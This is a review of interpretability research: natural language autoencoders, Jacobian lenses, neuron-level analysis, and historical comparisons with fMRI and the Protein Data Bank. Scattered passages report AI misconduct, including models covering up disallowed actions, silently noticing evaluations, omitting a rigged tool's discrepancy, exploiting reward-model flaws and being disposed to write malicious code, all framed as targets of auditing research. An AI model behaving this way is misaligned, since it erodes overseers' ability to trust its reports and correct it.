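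Anthropic also has more incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. According to Lindsey, investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator with one transcript and a few days needs a tool that gives some answer quickly, even if it leaves most of the network unexplained.

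### The case for full reverse-engineering

In safety work, a partial method can find signs of deception for people to follow up, but if it finds none, it may have missed them. Only a fairly complete account of a network could show that something is absent.

OpenAI has tried to make circuits easier to understand by changing the network itself. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so the circuits should be small enough to read.

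One of Gao and colleagues' tasks required the model to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a neuron in the first layer that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across their tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers with the same prediction error.

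Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and their developers found it hard to make them larger while keeping them interpretable. So far the approach has produced small models that people can understand, but it has not explained the models in general use.

Anthropic also continues to pursue decomposition. The goal of its August 2026 study of interference weights was still to read a network as one reads a computer program, but describing a one-layer model took 99 million connections, which is an argument for the pragmatic approach.

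### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, whereas an SAE describes it as a list of latents, each of which still needs a label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Kantamneni had earlier led the study in which SAE probes failed to help on 113 datasets.

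An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. It works like this:

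1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the text's last token, and the reconstructor learns to go from the summary to the activation. Without this preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input.
2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of a new activation.
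3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. The smaller the error, the higher the description's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn a high reward. Ordinary training improves the reconstructor on the same descriptions.

For example, if three descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely. After the preparatory step alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to 60 to 80%.

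The loss does not reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which indicates that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The more serious problem is that the verbalizer makes things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. It was right about broad themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers can check a description's claims about the text, but they have no similar way to check its claims about the model's thinking. *how robust are natural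 language autoencoders* declines to call even an implausible description false. For example, if a description of a baking recipe mentions dogs, it is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was computing something related to dogs.

Interventions give some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the earlier rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the line about the carrot, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed the related words, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. The model switched to the new rhyme only about half the time, and some of its lines were odd.

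Another experiment is more convincing because the edit did not include the answer. A system prompt told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match the edited description, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

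### What NLAs found in audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. These descriptions led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

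In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The team tested this hypothesis with an older method, an attribution graph, and found latents for numbers ending in 91 that were active before the call.

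The team also looked for cases in which a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it. They took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might also detect unspoken awareness.

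The clearest comparison with SAEs used a version of the auditing game in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had learnt to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI answers. An AI agent had to discover this without access to the training data. Agents with an NLA could discover it, but SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. The SAE had latents for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

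This is the kind of proxy task that the DeepMind team had asked for, although it involves only one model. The result also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and the output of NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained documents describing the flaws, a plain search did well and the NLA added nothing.

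### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that converts a middle-layer activation into logits as if it came from the last layer. Neuronpedia uses the same shortcut to list the tokens that a latent promotes. The shortcut works badly in early layers, where the model may store a concept in a different direction from the one it uses in the last layer.

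The J-lens estimates how the later layers change that direction. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives how much one coordinate of the final residual stream changes when one coordinate at layer ℓ changes slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h_ℓ, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual conversion to token probabilities:

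lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's rescaling step, W_U is its table for producing logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. At the end of the model, the first raises the score of "the" and the second raises the score of "Texas". In layer 10 the model stores Texas as (1, 0), and the later layers swap the coordinates. The logit lens decodes (1, 0) as "the". The J-lens first applies the Jacobian of the swap, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it decodes the vector as "Texas".

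Averaging matters because the same concept leads to different words in different prompts. A Texas direction mainly helps produce "Austin" in the Dallas question, but averaged over many prompts, it should mainly make the model more likely to write "Texas".

In one example, a prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but in the middle layers the lens showed "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These are selected examples, and a single word such as "reward" doesn't show whether the model is seeking a reward or reading about one.

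Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that suppressed the directions the lens identifies in the model's activations. The model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper compares these directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access. It takes no position on whether models have experiences, and the lens's usefulness doesn't depend on the comparison being right.

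The basic J-lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A later method, the R-lens, changes how the software computes the gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, combined this with a further change to make the J++ lens. They noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so they sorted each layer's activations into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each cluster, and combined the Jacobians using learnt weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The result is still one table per layer, so it can replace the original lens without other changes. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they describe the work as preliminary.

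### The return to single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, questioned the reason for moving away from neurons, arguing that most neurons in modern language models can be understood without an SAE. In many of these models, a neuron multiplies two values read from the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

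Earlier studies had found neurons much less interpretable. Bricken and colleagues' raters gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard of judgement have all changed since then, so the 90% figure does not show how much each contributed. Cammarata also warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

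Cammarata explains such mixtures by saying that neurons branch out from one meaning into related ones as the model trains. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron would seem polysemantic to someone who saw only the first and last stages.

The essay also revisits InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated ones. Nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons it seemed to be spread across.

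Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each input raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The team then traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

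The team had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- *Detection.* A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- *Simulation.* The team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
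- *Writing new text.* A language model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest of the three because, as with SAE labels, random text is unlikely to show that a description is too broad. Simulation is a better test because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the model depends on. However, it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

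### Two posts from Anthropic Fellows

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, re-examines the older objections by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

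Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read these outputs. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts in different prompts. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. Getting a model to forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

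*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also fallen short of such classifiers. For steering, neurons were about as effective as trained methods and needed no training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

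### Fewer neurons by share, more by number

Goodfire's figures on sparsity came from one model. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported results for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%.

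Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
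| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or about 8%, but it also kept every neuron in another expert that is always on. Including that expert raises the share kept to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

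These results are compatible with the claim that individual neurons are readable, because they concern how many neurons there are to read. Even if each neuron has a single function, 286,000 for one token is far too many for a person to read. A circuit for a particular behaviour may need far fewer. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

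testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different concern. Researchers took up interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which prompts they use to judge whether a neuron is understandable. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web text might do something else on the unusual inputs that worry safety researchers. Restricting the analysis to strong activations adds to this concern, because a rare but important use of a neuron may not be among them.

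### Does this refute superposition?

Cammarata's essay is good evidence that researchers concluded too much from a few polysemantic neurons. But monosemantic neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so there are 48 directions per dimension. The directions therefore have to overlap, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Having more directions than dimensions also produces the interference weights that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes.

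The neuron results weaken the argument that researchers must train an SAE before they can study an MLP layer. They help much less with reading the connections between layers. Neurons exist only in MLPs, so researchers still need other methods to explain what attention heads move and what the residual stream contains at a given point.

### How the new methods reached other researchers

All three approaches spread quickly, though their developers released different things.

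| Method | What the developers made available | Early work by others |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | Training code, trained NLAs for open models and a Neuronpedia demo | A robustness study and a proposed extension to several layers |
| Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Neuronpedia readings for open models | Reproductions on open models, and the R-lens by October |
| J++ lens, October 2026 | Code, fitted lenses and a Neuronpedia demo | Too recent to judge |
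| Goodfire's neuron study, November 2026 | An online atlas of neurons | Sparsity tests on 23 models within 18 days |

While Anthropic was developing the NLA, Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, with a verbalizer, a reconstructor and the same kind of reward. So at least part of the speed came from ideas already in circulation. Neuronpedia invited users to train their own NLAs and submit them. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that takes the difference between the input and output of a group of layers and describes the computation in between. Its developer presents it as work in progress.

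The J-lens spread even to people who had no code for it. It consists of one averaged table per layer, which makes it far easier to copy than a cross-layer transcoder. The developer of *JLence* found no public code and rebuilt the method from its description in a few hundred lines of PyTorch. *JLence* runs on a laptop, on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives step-by-step instructions for a small reproduction on an open model.

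### Which tools survived

The libraries for reading and changing activations were the least affected, because they never depended on SAEs. An NLA needs an activation from the residual stream, the J-lens also needs gradients, and a neuron study needs the values inside an MLP. TransformerLens and nnsight provide all three. vLLM-Lens reaches only the residual stream, but it can still record the input for an NLA or an already fitted J-lens.

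Neuronpedia also adapted well. Its developers could use much the same page format for neurons as for latents, and they added separate displays for NLAs and lenses. The methods for testing automatic descriptions carried over too. Goodfire's detection and simulation tests are derived from tests that researchers used on neurons in 2023 and later on SAE latents.

Trained dictionaries were no longer the central method, but researchers still used them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE latents to check whether an NLA's descriptions had independent support. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* presented a new kind of SAE that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation. In November, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced the attention and MLP parts of every layer in GPT-2 with transcoders to look for circuits. Dictionaries are still useful to anyone who needs a fixed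 list of components to count, compare and switch off, since an NLA may describe the same activation differently each time.

Of the shared tools, benchmarks carried over least well. Most of SAEBench's metrics require a dictionary of latents, so they cannot score a paragraph of text or a ranked list of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to devise their own evaluations for NLAs, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey compared the J++ lens only with other lenses. The auditing game can in principle test any method, because it scores only the auditor's conclusion. But the NLA study changed both the agent and the grading rules, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the previous version.

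## How fast shared methods arrived compared with other sciences

In late 2023, most people who wanted a sparse autoencoder for a language model had to train it themselves. By 2026, outsiders could try some interpretability methods, such as natural language autoencoders, as soon as the developers announced them.

Wide use alone does not make a method shared. A shared method should pass three tests:

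- *Use by outsiders.* People who did not develop the method can apply it without the developers' help.
- *Compatible results.* Researchers can compare or combine results from different groups.
- *Agreed scoring.* Researchers have a common way to tell a good result from a bad one.

Anthropic's internal tool Garcon failed the first test. OpenAI's Microscope passed it in 2020, but vision researchers still lacked agreed scoring.

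### Dates and intervals

The table gives the first prominent result for each of four methods that researchers use on language models, and the number of months from that result to each shared resource. Hanna and colleagues date TransformerLens to 2022 and SAELens to 2024 without giving months, so some intervals are ranges.

| Method | First result | Library | Public data | Browser | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
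| Circuits of heads and neurons | December 2021 | TransformerLens, 2022 (1–12) | Code for the indirect-object circuit, 2022 (1–12) | Neuronpedia's neuron pages, summer 2023 (18–20) | MIB, 2025 (37–48) |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | SAELens, 2024 (4–15) | SAEs for GPT-2 small, early 2024 (4–6) | Neuronpedia's latent pages, early 2024 (4–6) | SAEBench, 2024 (4–15) |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | circuit-tracer, May 2025 (2) | Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, already public | Neuronpedia, May 2025 (2) | None in common use |
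| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Training code, May 2026 (0) | Trained NLAs, May 2026 (0) | Neuronpedia demo, May 2026 (0) | None in common use |

Libraries, data and browsers came sooner with each new method, and for NLAs they came with the first paper. Benchmarks took longer. Circuit research went at least three years without a shared benchmark before MIB, and the two newest methods still lack one.

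These four methods all caught on. The table leaves out methods that nobody adopted, because those never got a library, so it can't show how fast a typical method spreads.

The start dates are also debatable. Hanna and colleagues credit earlier work with the first circuits made of latents, including one of the two SAE papers of autumn 2023, which found them by switching off latents one at a time. Counting from that paper, circuit-tracer took 20 months to arrive instead of two. Hanna and colleagues cite work from 1997 for the idea of a sparse dictionary itself.

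### Who uses the tools, and whether they fit together

TransformerLens clearly passes the test of use by outsiders. depscope's *transformer-lens*, an entry in a software package index, listed 19,350 downloads a week in 2026. Automated systems download a package again each time they rebuild a project, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users. A supporter's earlier count of more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library is better evidence of use, though it doesn't show how many led to published research.

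Outsiders also build on the public releases. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, for example, are studying individual weights in the small Python model that OpenAI trained with very few connections. They set one weight at a time to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change over many samples of code. They aim to write a short program that correctly predicts when each weight matters. Lin and colleagues featured this project on Neuronpedia's blog, along with Davide Zani's tool for steering a model with a single typed command and Melissa Wessel's tool for showing two latents side by side.

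The tools do less well on compatibility. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues still described the tools for circuits of latents as "complex and spread across multiple libraries". They divided the work into four steps: training the dictionaries, finding the latents that matter, displaying and labelling the circuit, and changing latents to test it. Many libraries could train dictionaries, but before circuit-tracer only feature-circuits could find the circuits, and its users could not label them interactively. Some libraries also did not work easily with others. As a result, many studies used dictionaries but few assembled the latents into circuits.

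Circuit-tracer was meant to fix this, and its developers wanted it to accept transcoders from any training library. Some of the compatibility since then comes from the same people working on several projects. Neuronpedia and SAELens belong to one organisation, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, who had worked on nnsight, and David Chanin, who develops SAELens, both contributed to a later version of circuit-tracer. A small group that already works together can settle on a format quickly. OpenMOSS in Shanghai and researchers at Meta later adapted their own work to the same tools, which is more impressive.

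The field is weakest on agreed scoring. Researchers have had common scores for SAEs since 2024, but Chanin's audit found that two of SAEBench's metrics were too unreliable to use. Groups even disagree on how many latents two training runs share, because each group chooses its own threshold for a match.

### Language researchers started earlier

Measuring from 2021 leaves out years of earlier work on language models. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities. One developed within natural language processing, the field that builds and studies software for human language. The other began with the Circuits thread on image models, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and then moved to language models without engaging with the researchers already studying them.

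The older community had published focused analyses of neural language models by 2016, mostly of recurrent networks. Its researchers used probes, studied attention patterns and linked single neurons to sentiment or grammar. Many checked their findings about neurons by intervening on the model. Their first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. The main conference added an interpretability track in 2020, the year "Zoom In" was published.

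TransformerLens took about six years to arrive if the count starts in 2016, 22 to 33 months if it starts with "Zoom In", and at most a year if it starts with the first transformer circuits. There is some case for the last start date, since Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that explaining how pairs of attention heads work together went beyond earlier studies of single heads. But the later community also used probes and interventions on neurons, and for those methods an earlier one is fairer.

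The newcomers also repeated earlier researchers' mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded by adding control experiments and limiting probe complexity. Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with SAE labels in 2025, after public sites had collected tens of millions of them.

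This part of AI research already had shared libraries. Hanna and colleagues point to Captum, released by 2020, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output and works on both text and images.

### SPM and functional MRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Its best-known software, SPM, began as a tool for an older kind of scan, which followed a radioactive tracer through the brain. According to Ashburner's *SPM* (2012), Karl Friston started writing the program at a London hospital around 1991. His unit gave it to collaborators and other interested centres worldwide, and within a few years it was the most popular way to analyse these tracer studies.

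Functional MRI (fMRI) appeared at about the same time. Some early fMRI studies used SPM unchanged, and the 1995 version added the first parts designed for fMRI, about four years after the first demonstrations. SPM could be adapted this quickly because most of the program already existed. Similarly, circuit-tracer took only two months partly because it ran on TransformerLens.

SPM also made results easier to compare by stretching each person's brain scan to fit a standard template. A location in one study then corresponded to roughly the same location in another. The 1996 version used a new template with slightly different coordinates, so Ashburner advises researchers to report which version they used. Users of TransformerLens have a similar problem, since versions 2 and 3 can give different activations for the same model and prompt.

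### Errors that took decades to find

A functional MRI analysis divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for activity. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, a scan with no real activity will still produce about 130 false positives on average. Researchers therefore need to correct for the number of tests.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues used SPM to analyse scans of a dead salmon without this correction. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, they found a cluster of active voxels in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spine. Both disappeared when they applied either of two standard corrections.

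Every major software package already included a correction, but researchers didn't always use it. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 applied one, but only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session did. Studies continued to omit it for years. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

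A later discovery was more serious because it concerned a correction itself. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring active voxels instead of single ones. They first keep the voxels that pass a threshold, and then ask whether any cluster is larger than chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested this on real scans:

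1. They took public scans of 396 healthy people who had been resting, with no task to do.
2. They invented a timetable for a task, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest.
3. They drew 20 or 40 people at random and ran a standard group analysis, as if the task had been real.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted how often the software reported any active cluster.

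The error rate should have been 5%, but it was as high as 60% for clusters built with a loose first threshold of 1 in 100. A stricter threshold of 1 in 1,000 worked much better, and tests of single voxels stayed at or below 5%. SPM used the stricter threshold by default, while FSL, another common package, used the looser one. However, FSL's recommended method for group studies had a much lower error rate than the others.

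The main cause was the software's wrong assumption that the similarity in noise between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the formula predicts. Reshuffling the data to see what chance produces avoids this assumption and was usually accurate.

The published paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to 3 million analyses in three packages. Discover's *When Brain Imaging Goes Awry* reported false-positive rates of up to 70% for one variation. The wording of *Cluster failure* led many readers to think that most of the field's results were in doubt. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the team changed the paper's summary to question the validity of "a number of fMRI studies". Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, later estimated that at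 least 10% of about 23,000 published studies, or at least 2,300, had used the looser threshold, though many of their findings may still be true.

This audit came 22 years after SPM began offering a cluster test in 1994. Scanning people is expensive, and developers had mostly checked their methods on simulated data. The audit became practical once many laboratories had put their scans in a public collection.

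### Interpretability's own dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues compare interpretability with the salmon study. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and looked for patterns that matched whether a review was positive. They found several, and a simple probe also predicted this better than guessing. The model had learnt nothing, so the patterns could not be evidence that it had learnt about sentiment.

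Correcting for the number of tests would remove the first set of patterns, as it did for the salmon. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a harder problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. For probes and SAEs, many different models may fit the same activations, while for circuits the ambiguity comes from backup mechanisms. Researchers who share a tool can agree without solving this problem, because the tool will tend to lead them all to the same explanation.

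The proposed remedy relies on controls that are easier to run on neural networks than in brain imaging. Researchers can repeat the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, with one block reset, or from partway through training. Each copy is easy to make and lets them test a different alternative explanation.

Brain imaging also shows how disagreement can be exaggerated. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which research groups analysed the same scans and reached different conclusions. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the apparent conflict in such cases to the usual way of drawing results, which hides everything just below the significance threshold. When researchers displayed the weaker results too, the groups agreed more than people had thought. Counting only pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.7 can mislead in the same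 way, because it treats a pair at 0.69 as no match.

### The Protein Data Bank

Structural biology took much longer to share its results. *PDB Pioneers*, from RCSB PDB, the organisation that runs the American part of the Protein Data Bank, dates the field to 1958, when John Kendrew worked out the atomic structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The archive opened 13 years later with seven structures, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB History*. RCSB PDB dates the announcement to 20 October 1971. The coordinates of every atom made a large file for the time, so depositors sent them to the archive, which sent copies by post to anyone who wanted them.

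Depositing a structure was voluntary, and agreement on standards came slowly. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (Berman and Burley, 2025) describes the main steps. The archive adopted a widely used file format in 1976. In the 1980s researchers petitioned journals to require deposits because they feared losing valuable data, and an international committee published guidelines in 1989. Most journals eventually agreed. The archive did not require the experimental data behind structures from X-ray crystallography, the oldest method, until 2008. Having the data let its software check each proposed structure against the measurements. Task forces then set criteria for each experimental method, and every new structure now gets a validation report that journal reviewers can read.

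The archive passes all three tests, but it didn't pass the last test well until half a century after the first structure. It held 10,000 structures by 1999 and more than 230,000 by early 2025, and users downloaded 3.1 billion files in 2023. Structural biologists now probably make up less than 1% of its users. Interpretability has no equivalent of the validation report. Neuronpedia displays some labels that nobody has scored, and researchers can publish an SAE without running any particular test on it.

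### Was interpretability unusually fast?

The intervals in this table run from each field's first result.

| | Protein structures | Functional MRI | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 1958 | About 1991 | September 2023 |
| Shared archive or software | Protein Data Bank, 1971 (13 years) | SPM95 (about 4 years) | Public SAEs and browser, early 2024 (4–6 months) |
| Major review of the checks | Task forces, from 2008 (50 years) | *Cluster failure*, 2016 (about 25 years) | Chanin's audit, May 2026 (32 months) |

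SAEs appear to have become a shared method far faster by this measure, but much of the difference comes from what researchers had to share. Early structural biologists purified proteins from sources such as whale muscle, grew crystals and recorded X-rays on film. As late as 1992, the archive still sent out its data on magnetic tape. An interpretability researcher's model and SAE are both files that can be sent to a colleague within minutes. SPM is a closer comparison because it is also software, but in 1991 its developers had no public code-sharing sites.

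A fairer test would compare interpretability with other kinds of machine learning research in the same years, where common libraries seem to have been normal already, judging by Captum. Starting a library also takes much less time than making it work on most models. TransformerLens dates from 2022 but did not support a broad range of models until version 3 in April 2026, which Larson says took more than a year of work.

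Criticism also came quickly, which is harder to explain. Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, and Chanin audited SAEBench within about two and a half years of its release. Lower costs are part of the reason, since a researcher can retrain an SAE many times for less money than it takes to scan a few hundred people. But SPM was also software, and more than 20 years passed before anyone checked its cluster test so thoroughly on real data.

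### Fast agreement or too much investment in one method?

A field can also agree quickly because everyone has bet on the same approach. Google DeepMind's team speculated in 2025 that researchers had put too much effort into SAEs. Among the libraries that Hanna and colleagues list, many trained dictionaries but only one found circuits with them, which supports this view. Once public dictionaries made one kind of experiment easy, researchers had good reason to do more of it, whether or not it was the most useful kind.

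The shared dictionaries also helped researchers discover the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues could test SAE probes on 113 datasets because Google had already trained the SAEs. If every group had trained its own SAEs, a bad result could have been due to poor training. Concentrating on one method may have wasted some effort, but it produced a clearer answer sooner.

The Protein Data Bank avoided depending on a single method by storing structures, which different methods could all produce. It began with X-ray crystallography, then accepted structures from nuclear magnetic resonance and electron microscopy as these became practical. In 2024 it released 5,793 new structures from electron microscopy, compared with 9,241 from crystallography. Interpretability's closest equivalents are the libraries that record activations, but researchers have not yet agreed on a common format for explanations.
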